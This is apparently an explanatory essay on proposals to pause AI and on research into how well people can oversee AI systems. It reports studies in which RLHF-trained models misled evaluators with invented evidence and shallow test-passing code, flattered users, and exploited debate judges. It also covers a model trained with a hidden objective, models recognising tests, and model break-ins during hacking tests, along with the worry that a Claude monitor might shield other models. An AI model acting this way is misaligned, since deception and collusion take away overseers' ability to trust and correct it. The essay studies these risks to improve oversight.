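One commenter thinks the progress is easy to explain, because machines made slaves less useful to the rich and cameras gave public figures a reason to behave well. If so, people may have become better behaved without becoming much wiser, and the commenter cites how they still treat animals as evidence. Another possible explanation is that ideas pass through a huge network of people who have different blind spots and correct one another. On that view, letting a few AI models do most of the world's thinking would be dangerous, because everyone would then share the same blind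 spots.

These explanations lead to different policies, so preserving the right conditions requires knowing which of them mattered. The explanation about machines and cameras suggests that halting technology could also halt moral progress, although most proposals for a pause leave technologies other than AI alone. The explanation about networks suggests protecting variety and free argument.

### Fallible people would also run the pause

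If people are too flawed to build AI safely, they may also be too flawed to pause it safely. They would have to choose the limits, inspect one another's computers and resist the temptation to break the limits for decades or longer, even though people are bad at long-term strategy. The officials running the pause would also enjoy the power and status of the job.

Dai can reply that mistakes about a pause are usually easier to undo than mistakes about building AI, since governments can raise a limit that turns out to be too low. People have the same flaws whether they build AI or pause it, but their mistakes are less dangerous when they pause it, so it makes sense to prefer a pause.

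The reply works for a short pause but gets weaker as the pause gets longer. A world authority that could monitor every researcher and chip for centuries might be as hard to remove as a superintelligence, and it would have the power to derail progress that Dai wants to deny to everyone. Some readers of *The Long (Self-)Correction* thought his preferred name, "The Long Correction", sounded Orwellian and reminded them of prisons. Dai wants to keep a somewhat negative name to remind people that they are starting from a very flawed state.

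He recognised the problem of power in 2019, when he wrote that the cautious course would be to put nobody in such a corrupting position, but that he didn't know how to do this. The essay on self-correction doesn't solve the problem either. A series of shorter pauses, each needing fresh approval, would give officials less chance to entrench themselves. But it would also give people more chances to end the process too early, as Dai fears they will.

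### A different reason to pause

Dai criticises the idea of an AI pause but isn't against pausing. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says early AI safety researchers made a clear mistake by not stressing that alignment might be impossible to solve in time without a long pause. He also thinks some risks that don't involve an AI takeover probably require a pause of several decades. For example, people may have to understand consciousness before they can know how to treat AI systems well.

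Dai challenges the usual reason for pausing. If researchers discovered next year how to make any AI do exactly what its makers intended, Amodei could speed up again, and the countries in MIRI's proposed agreement could start lifting their limits. Dai would still want them to wait, because he doesn't trust the makers' intentions or their ability to work out what they ought to intend.

A commenter told Dai that supporters of a pause deliberately leave its purpose vague, because they disagree about the long-term solution but all need time to find one. Dai thought this made sense and said he didn't want to replace the term "AI pause" where it fitted. People who expect to need five years can therefore support the same pause at first as people who expect to need five hundred, but they will later disagree about whether the work is finished.

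Pacing is harder to reconcile with Dai's view. A company can speed up its safety work by moving a hundred people to alignment, but the human flaws he describes have changed only over centuries, if at all. Companies that slowed to half speed would reach superintelligence a few years later, and the people in charge would have much the same flaws.

### Why safety measures might make things worse

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne draw a still more uncomfortable conclusion from human fallibility. They imagine, in *AI Safety*, a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so refusing would be kinder.

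They make the same argument about AI:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI is likely to be more powerful when it comes.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people shouldn't make AI safer. This is presented as a puzzle, and readers are invited to say which premise is false. A failure here means an event that kills at least 10,000 people, so the Hugging Face break-in doesn't count.

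The most obvious claim to question is that failure is certain. Suppose that without safety measures AI fails early and kills 10,000 people. With them, there is a chance s that it never fails, but if it does fail it kills a million. The measures reduce expected deaths only if (1 − s) × 1,000,000 is less than 10,000, so s has to be more than 99%. If the possible damage grows faster, s has to be even closer to 100%.

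Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can get that close. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, such as regulators, programmers or a switch that cuts the power, and their reliability has a limit. Safety also requires precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. They compare it to darts, where a bullseye a tenth of the size can be more than ten times as hard to hit. They think using AI to improve safety doesn't solve this problem. Even if AI's power to protect and to harm grew equally fast, the balance between them would fluctuate, and a brief swing towards harm could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

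They consider the reply that people learn from failures, and answer that if safety measures make each failure worse, repeated failures only add to the damage. This answer overlooks how much people can learn from a small failure. Amodei changed his mind about pacing partly because of a break-in that did little harm, and OpenAI paused some of its training. People who learn that much from a small accident may never let AI become capable enough to cause the larger one.

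Their third premise, which matters most for a pause, is also open to doubt. Chalk is dangerous only because the climber keeps going up. If she stays on a ledge at four feet, the chalk simply makes her less likely to fall. Similarly, if governments cap the power of AI, safety measures can make failure less likely without making it worse. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and limits on hardware as possible consequences of their argument, and these seem a better response to it than giving up on safety.

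Like Dai, they believe safety can't be much more reliable than the people it depends on. Dai is more hopeful, since he thinks people might improve. His fears are also broader, because he thinks AI that obediently carried out foolish wishes could be disastrous even if nothing malfunctioned.

Both arguments may set too high a standard. Humanity has never been wise, and has managed without wisdom because it survived most of its mistakes. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested protecting this ability to survive mistakes. If errors stay small and slow enough for people to correct, self-correction should happen by default, without anyone having to fix human nature first.

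If people have a 1% chance of making a disastrous mistake each time they take an irreversible step, the chance of at least one disaster over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Halving either the risk per step or the number of steps would lower this to about 39%. Governments could probably halve the number of steps much sooner than anyone could make people twice as reliable.

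## What the extra time would be used for, and how much is needed

A pause could last six months or several thousand years, depending on what people want from it.

| Purpose | How long it might take |
|---|---|
| Learning to align more capable AI | Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly; Lifland thinks many years |
| Improving security and regulation | Probably several years, since some of the inspection technology doesn't exist yet |
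| Public debate about how to use AI | No agreed figure, but at least as long as elections and lawmaking take |
| Solving problems that aligned AI would leave, such as concentration of power | Several decades for some of them, according to Dai |
| Repairing human judgement | Unknown; Ord would ideally allow thousands of years for the Long Reflection, which he sees as part of the same process |

People could work on all of these at once, so the length of the pause depends on which goals they consider essential and how long the slowest of those takes. Someone who only wants better alignment might be ready to resume after five years, while someone who also wants to understand consciousness might want to wait much longer.

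### Amodei's year or two

When campaigners first proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because of the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are a "gold mine" for learning how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if slowing down gave them even a year or two more to spend on alignment before AI reached critical abilities.

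The idea that extra time is worth more late in AI development than early is older than his essay. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) lists it among the objections to slowing down. If safety work is nearly useless until just before someone builds the dangerous system, an early delay may do no harm, but it gains little.

Amodei is too dismissive of what a pause in 2023 could have achieved. *We're not ready*, an essay from that year, argued that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the best models. It also suggested that the right length for a pause, or for a series of small steps with pauses between them, might be decades or more. Even the comparison with bacteria leaves room for useful research. Biologists learned a great deal about how human genes work from bacteria, though nothing about lying. Similarly, researchers could have used a pause in 2023 to study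 how a model stores information, but not how a swarm of agents plans a break-in.

Researchers might also make progress without stronger models. Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, thought most alignment theory from before GPT-3 had turned out to be useless. But a reply to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* points out that relatively few people have worked on theoretical alignment, so its poor record doesn't prove much. If theorists got stuck during a pause, governments could end it and let capabilities grow slowly.

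### Why others want many years

Lifland doesn't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up safety research as the companies hope.

He and Amodei may be using different standards. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and each year of research halves it. Two years would cut it to 5%, which is a great reduction, but getting it below 0.1% would take nearly eight years. So two people could agree on how fast research goes and still disagree on how much time it needs. But in November Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", which is close to Lifland's standard. A year or two seems short for that, unless research goes much faster than in this example. Both estimates are judgements, since nobody can measure how far alignment research still has to go.

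Paul Christiano, who had been more hopeful than Yudkowsky about learning from weaker systems, now wants a pause too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6–12 months. Christiano wants a pause to last until alignment and security are much better, and doesn't specify a number of years. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is possible but not the most likely outcome. He has not seen a plan that would make it likely to go well if someone built it that soon.

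If dangerous AI is only a year away, one extra year doubles the time researchers have left. But Amodei's proposals would probably gain less than a year. He proposes that companies wait before using each new AI model for research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

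In those results, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days adds about 1.9 days of delay for each extra day of waiting. If that rate held for longer waits, companies would have to wait about six months after each model to gain a full year. Limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research might suit Amodei's aim better, since Larsen and Dean estimated that their version of such a limit would gain about a year.

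### Security, regulation and public debate

Companies can make some security improvements quickly. Anthropic, for instance, is delaying its next pretraining run partly to protect its models' weights from theft. Inspectors verifying an international agreement would need longer, because the chips that would make their work easier are probably still years away.

Regulators would also need time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* proposes that AI companies make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Before going ahead, a company would need a neutral third party to certify that it met clear standards. A government could fairly quickly set up an agency to do this, but the agency would struggle to judge the cases until researchers had better ways of measuring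 the risks, which alignment also requires.

Amodei also wants to give the public more time to decide how society should use AI. It would be hard to speed this up with better models, because people have to hear the arguments, change their minds and vote. AI went from GPT-4 to Astra in three and a half years, less than one American presidential term. A pause of a year or two would give voters at most one more congressional election.

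Voters would also need something specific to debate. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested that supporters of a pause describe what the world would be like under one. Supporters might argue, for example, that the models of 2031 could keep producing breakthroughs in medicine and manufacturing for years without further frontier development. Voters could then compare that future with the one the companies were offering.

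### Problems that alignment would not solve

Post-alignment problems are the dangers that would remain even if researchers learned to align AI. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* lists misuse, AI-enabled coups, permanent mass unemployment, the treatment of animals and of AI systems, and moral error, among others. Any one of them could make the future catastrophically bad, so solving the rest would not be enough. Researchers who tackle them one at a time may not finish, but a single pause would give everyone more time.

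The essay argues that leaving these problems to an aligned superintelligence would fail whichever way people built it. If its values were permanent, people would have to settle the moral questions before building it. If it was corrigible, meaning that it obeyed the people controlling it and let them change its goals, the moral questions could wait, but the first person to control it could use it to take over the world. People would therefore have to solve at least misuse and concentration of power in advance.

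One commenter objected that a superintelligence could take a middle way, refusing to help anyone seize power but allowing changes to its values through a legitimate process that many groups must approve. The essay's writer answered that the refusal would itself be a permanent value, that nobody knows how to build it in, and that a small mistake in it might last forever. The commenter seems right that the choice isn't limited to two extremes, since constitutions also make some changes difficult without ruling them out. But somebody would need time to design the process and make it work, which is another use for a pause. The commenter also wanted to pause or at least slow down considerably.

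Another commenter thought that most of these problems would reduce to a struggle for power. A superintelligence that faithfully served one person would protect animals or prevent coups if that person wanted it to, so the outcome would depend on who was in the room when people first switched it on. The commenter compared this to getting the right person elected president. The writer replied that power-hungry people would almost certainly win such a contest.

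If the commenter is right, extra time would help less than it would with a scientific problem, because reformers could use a pause to build fairer institutions but the people in charge could also use it to entrench themselves. Dai worries that the economics of advanced AI may favour concentrated power so strongly that no good solution exists, in which case even a very long pause would only postpone the problem.

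Dai's other examples, such as understanding consciousness, look more like research. People may need metaphilosophy to tell sound arguments from merely convincing ones, so that they can defend themselves against highly persuasive AI. He expects this work to take at least several decades, judging by how slowly philosophers have progressed on the foundations of ethics and mathematics. That past progress is a rough guide, because few people have worked in those fields and they had no help from AI. Dai has noted that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, since philosophers don't have to wait for experiments.

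Finding the answer may not be enough either. *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* notes that factory farming persists even though nearly all moral philosophers agree it is wrong. The essay still favours a pause, with doubts about whether one is achievable or would help.

### Does each extra year help less than the last?

William MacAskill, who developed the Long Reflection with Ord, argued in an online exchange with Dai that short slowdowns during the period when AI rapidly improves its own software do the most good for the effort they take. If the benefit of slowing down grows with the logarithm of that period's length, every doubling adds the same benefit. Stretching the period from six months to a year would do as much good as stretching it from ten years to 20, and would be much easier. He suspected that the returns diminish even faster, as they do in most research,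 because more time doesn't help once a problem is solved.

Dai replied that success might require solving several problems, and gave an example. The chance of solving one problem after x years is

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10).

The chance of solving one problem with x extra years, f(x), starts at 50%, and every ten years halves the chance of failure. If people must solve four such independent problems, the chance of solving them all is f(x)^4.

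| Years of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

Each decade adds half as much to the chance of solving a single problem as the decade before. But the second decade adds 27 percentage points to the chance of solving all four, slightly more than the 25 from the first. Progress on one problem is worth little while the others are likely to remain unsolved, and more as people get closer to solving them.

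Short pauses still do some good in Dai's example. The first year raises the chance of complete success from 6.3% to 8.1%, a gain of 1.8 points. The most valuable year, about a decade in, adds 2.9 points. But a two-year pause would leave a 90% chance of at least one failure. The example is therefore a better argument for continuing a pause than for refusing a short one.

The result depends on several assumptions:

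- **The number of problems.** With only two, the first decade adds the most. With ten, the first year adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the second decade adds nearly four times as much as the first.
- **Independence.** If one discovery would solve all four problems, the chance of solving them all is the same as the chance of solving one, and each decade adds less.
- **The need for all four.** If solving three problems brings three-quarters of the benefit, the expected benefit also follows the column for a single problem.
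- **The starting point.** If people already had an 80% chance of solving each problem without a pause, every decade would add less than the last.
- **Steady progress.** If AI made the work ten times as fast, the table would cover three years instead of 30, and a two-year pause would raise the chance of complete success from 6% to 59%.

The length of a pause depends most on the pace of progress, which could explain much of the gap between estimates of a year or two and several decades. Whether all the problems must be solved depends partly on values. Someone content with a fairly good future can accept partial success, but Dai was thinking about a future that kept most of its potential value.

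He also thought there might be a threshold at which humanity understood enough to make a good decision about AI, such as to keep pausing until the risk was acceptable. The last bit of effort needed to reach that threshold would be very valuable. Nobody knows where it is, so a short pause might be enough to reach it.

### Does more time lead to more safety?

There is little direct evidence of what safety researchers could achieve during a pause. They used the more than three years between the 2023 letter and the Hugging Face break-in, but models also became far more capable in that time, so those years are weak evidence of what the same researchers could have done if capabilities had stood still.

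There is better evidence that strong models can help with the research. In one project, Anthropic had its models propose and test hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. Over a similar period of five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers by 23%. If that holds more widely, a year of research with today's models could achieve what would take several years with the models of 2023. But this was one problem with a measurable result, and people can't score answers about consciousness or political power the same way.

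AI also can't speed up everything. If it made half of the necessary work ten times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast. Safety tests, legislation and public debate could all be in the half that AI doesn't speed up.

Researchers would need access to strong models during the pause, so its scope would matter as much as its length. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that shutting down nearly all AI development could block the alignment research that the pause was for. It also argues that this research takes time even when AI does most of it. At each stage, there must be enough time to ensure that the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. One long pause would not guarantee that time if companies then rushed through several generations in a few months.

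MacAskill pointed out that people can also get more done without a slowdown. For example, they could prepare AI to work on the neglected problems months earlier than it otherwise would, without a treaty. Dai feared this could backfire, because people would have to judge the results and it might be easier for AI to win their approval than to make real progress. He said researchers already run into this constantly when they use one model to grade another during training. The same could happen during a pause, and people might end it early because they wrongly believed they had solved the problems.

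## How well people can oversee AI: the evidence

Researchers can test at least part of Dai's fear that AI will find it easier to win people's approval than to make real progress. They ask people questions with known answers, let an AI try to influence them, and count how often they answer correctly. In these experiments, people miss errors, defer to machines when they shouldn't, give in to flattery and persuasion, and overrate their own judgement. But people also do much better under some procedures than others, which complicates Dai's claim that they are unsafe as overseers.

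### Errors that evaluators miss

Developers often train a model on human ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This rewards correct answers only if the raters can recognise them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when raters often can't. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems, then gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, evaluators approved of more answers, although the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

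Although nobody had told them to deceive anyone, the models had learned to choose or invent evidence for wrong answers and to write programs that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models only for correct answers. The models then gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. This training did not reward good explanations, so evaluators often found correct answers about the passages unconvincing and said they were unsure. A company that compared the two kinds of model by human approval could easily pick the worse one.

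These models were weak by today's standards, and the evaluators were in a hurry. More time would help only if people spent it checking the right things. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators compared answers from several models over three rounds. They relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a wrong answer can also have.

### Deferring to the machine

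Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine and disregard evidence that it is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in aviation and monitoring jobs follow a machine's bad advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. Overlooking problems may matter more than following bad advice when people oversee AI, because someone who relies on an automated monitor may never look at what it misses.

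Some of the best trials come from medicine, and *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases and gave half of the doctors GPT-4 to help. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors who worked without it. In a later trial about treating patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without but took longer. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors working with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in any of these trials.

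Doctors, then, sometimes make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine that is right. Suppose an AI gives the right answer a proportion a of the time. A reviewer catches a proportion c of its errors and wrongly overrules a proportion w of its correct answers. The reviewer improves accuracy only if

(1 − a)c > aw.

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers, the reviewer has to catch more than 18% of its errors to improve accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy even if they catch every error.

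This formula gives all mistakes equal weight, which is reasonable for a quiz but not for preventing disasters. A reviewer who stops a hundred harmless actions and one catastrophic one has done a good job, but the company will notice the hundred delays long before it notices the catastrophe the reviewer prevented. As AI gets better at ordinary work, companies will have more reason to remove people from the process, even if those people still help prevent rare and serious failures.

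Experts doing their own jobs seem to defer to AI less than other people do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the few studies that found bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence of it.

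Time pressure may matter less than one might expect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites earlier research in which people under time pressure relied on machines more, and other research in which they relied on them less.

### Flattery and persuasion

People tend to like being told they are right, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who got sycophantic replies became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted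 the sycophantic model more and rated its answers as better. Personal conflicts differ greatly from technical oversight, but RLHF would reward sycophantic replies if people rated them higher, as these participants did.

AI can also change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

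Few political questions have answers that can be checked, so these results don't show how often AI talks people out of true beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) measured that directly in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether scientific claims about the disease were true. Each person gave a first answer, then spent three rounds questioning GPT-4o, which had been assigned one side to argue. That side was right about half the time.

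| Person's first answer | Side the adviser argued | Sessions | Person right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

Half of those who started with the right answer gave it up when the AI adviser argued against it. Across all sessions, the share of correct answers rose from about 61% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth, and fell from about 61% to 37% when it didn't. With a single adviser, the result depended much more on which side the AI took than on what the person already knew.

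### Confidence and forecasts

People who know the limits of their judgement can ask for help or wait. In early 2025, METR tested how well 16 experienced programmers could judge the effect of AI on their own work. The programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed the cut had been 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

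AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about programming today. The misjudgement is still informative because these people had just done the work themselves and were wrong about whether AI had helped at all. A company that asks its staff how much AI speeds up their research may get an equally unreliable answer.

Forecasters have also misjudged how fast AI would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

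| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
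| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

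These errors are less independent than they look. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and anyone who guessed wrong would have missed on most of the forecasts in the table. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment. Todd still gives supporters of a "surgical pause" a reason to worry, because forecasters with this record would probably tell them too late that it was time to stop.

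### Letting two AIs argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now disagree about pausing, proposed having two equally able AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges. If training rewards each AI for winning, each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The judge then only has to recognise a flaw when the other side points it out, rather than find it unaided. This can fail if the argument is long enough, because an honest AI may detect that a conclusion is false without being able to identify which of a thousand steps is wrong.

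Rahman and colleagues tested debate on the same COVID-19 claims. People's accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after they heard both sides, but went from 61% to 60% after they heard a single adviser. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with one adviser. For sceptics, debate's advantage was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

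Debate also made people's confidence more accurate. The usual measure is the Brier score,

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where N is the number of answers, pᵢ is how confident someone was in answer i, from 0 to 1, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a person who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after talking to one adviser. So with one adviser their confidence was worse than useless, and with a debate it was slightly better than nothing.

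A single adviser could still do better than a debate if it were usually honest. If it argued for the truth a proportion h of the time, people would be right about 84h + 37(1 − h) per cent of the time, which exceeds debate's 70 per cent once h is above 0.7. Debate therefore protects people from an AI that is often wrong or dishonest, but makes them somewhat less accurate with one that is nearly always right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports similar results from two studies in which people knew that the AI was usually right. Simple oversight procedures gave no overall advantage, although seeing arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong.

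The largest recent study with human judges gives debate weaker support than its headline suggests. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve with a single adviser.

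Those percentages fit a group of about 92 people, 15 more of whom were right after the debate than before. With so few people, the true accuracy after a debate could be from about 47% to 68%, so it might be no better than guessing. If the debates had merely confused everyone into answering at random, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to 50%. The group with a single adviser started at 51%, so random answering would not have raised its accuracy. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but chance could easily explain that result.

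Their review of earlier work also found mixed results. Debate has helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate has not consistently done better than asking the judge directly. That is a problem for overseeing superintelligence, because its advantage would come from what it could work out as much as from what it had read.

Using several judges might help. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote raised human accuracy from 46% to 65%. In theory, a larger panel should do even better if its members make mistakes independently and are right more often than not. The table compares majority votes among people who are each right 70% of the time, as after the COVID-19 debates, with majority votes among people who are each right 37% of the time, as when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer.

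| Independent judges | Majority right, if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 37% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 37% |
| 3 | 78% | 31% |
| 11 | 92% | 18% |

Adding people improves a good procedure but worsens a bad one. Real judges also make many of the same mistakes. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges discuss a case, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. On diverse panels, they gave up a wrong answer more often.

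AI judges might be cheaper than human ones, but the evidence on their accuracy is mixed. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, better than real people. In the 2026 experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although chance could explain the fall.

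### Help from AI critics

An AI can also criticise another's work without arguing for an answer of its own. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human programmers 63% of the time. The model sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the person improved the result, unlike in the medical trials.

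A critic's explanations can mislead people too. Umerenkov and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained significant errors. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. When checking is hard, they may only make the answer more convincing. Having people decide for themselves before they see the AI's advice also helps. But everyone in the COVID-19 experiment did that, and a single adviser still talked half of them out of a right answer.

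People probably have to use AI for some of this work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found the first three of its models' four break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the fourth break-in, which had happened in January, when they came across these transcripts in August while gathering material to show METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further incidents as serious as those four.

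One person working full-time would need more than 4,000 years to read all those transcripts at a minute each, and about 80 years to read only the suspicious ones. So the company had to rely on Claude to check Claude. If the checking model had the same blind spots as the models it was checking, or was inclined to protect them, people might not find out.

### Would an outside reviewer notice?

Amodei's plan for pacing relies on outside evaluators, and METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much such evaluators can find out. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim.

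A second review, in October, assessed the risk that the models themselves were misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that this risk was low, but acknowledged that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believed and might recognise tests more often than it thought. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

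That last doubt weakens the reassurance considerably. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance the risk is high, and that when the risk is low, reviewers say so 95% of the time. If they would spot a high risk 90% of the time, a report of low risk cuts the chance that the risk is high from 10% to about 1%. If they would spot it only half the time, the chance falls only to about 5.5%. A reviewer's conclusion is therefore worth little without some idea of how often the reviewer would miss a real problem.

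Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

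METR had wider access, but not all of what it saw could be made public. Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. So even well-informed experts could not settle the question, and nobody else can check how they weighed the evidence. A regulator with a legal right to the data could see this evidence but would still have to interpret it.

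### From quiz questions to abler systems

Experiments on human judgement need questions with known answers, but the people who oversee a superintelligence will have to judge plans and arguments that nobody can grade. Researchers therefore test how well ordinary people judge an AI that knows more than they do, as a stand-in for experts judging an AI more capable than any person.

The stand-in is probably too pessimistic in some ways. Experts have more at stake than people who judge a claim in about 11 minutes for a small payment, and they can spend weeks on a question, run their own tests and consult one another. The studies of automation bias suggest that these advantages make a real difference.

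A more important reason the experiments may be too optimistic is that the AIs in the COVID-19 and mirror-life debates had not been trained to beat their judges. They were only told to argue for one side. Wen and colleagues showed how quickly an AI trained on human approval learns to exploit weaknesses in human judgement. Training AIs to debate has had mixed effects so far. In one 2026 experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, it improved answers to mathematical questions, but the debaters also learned to exploit their judge, a weaker AI. In another, it made models less likely to cheat for rewards than a standard training method did.

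A few researchers have tested experts on tasks closer to real AI oversight. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams of researchers to investigate it without telling them what the aim was. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Experts with the right access can therefore discover a hidden aim, at least when they know there is something to look for and the model is no cleverer than they are.

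## Whether human judgement can be made good enough

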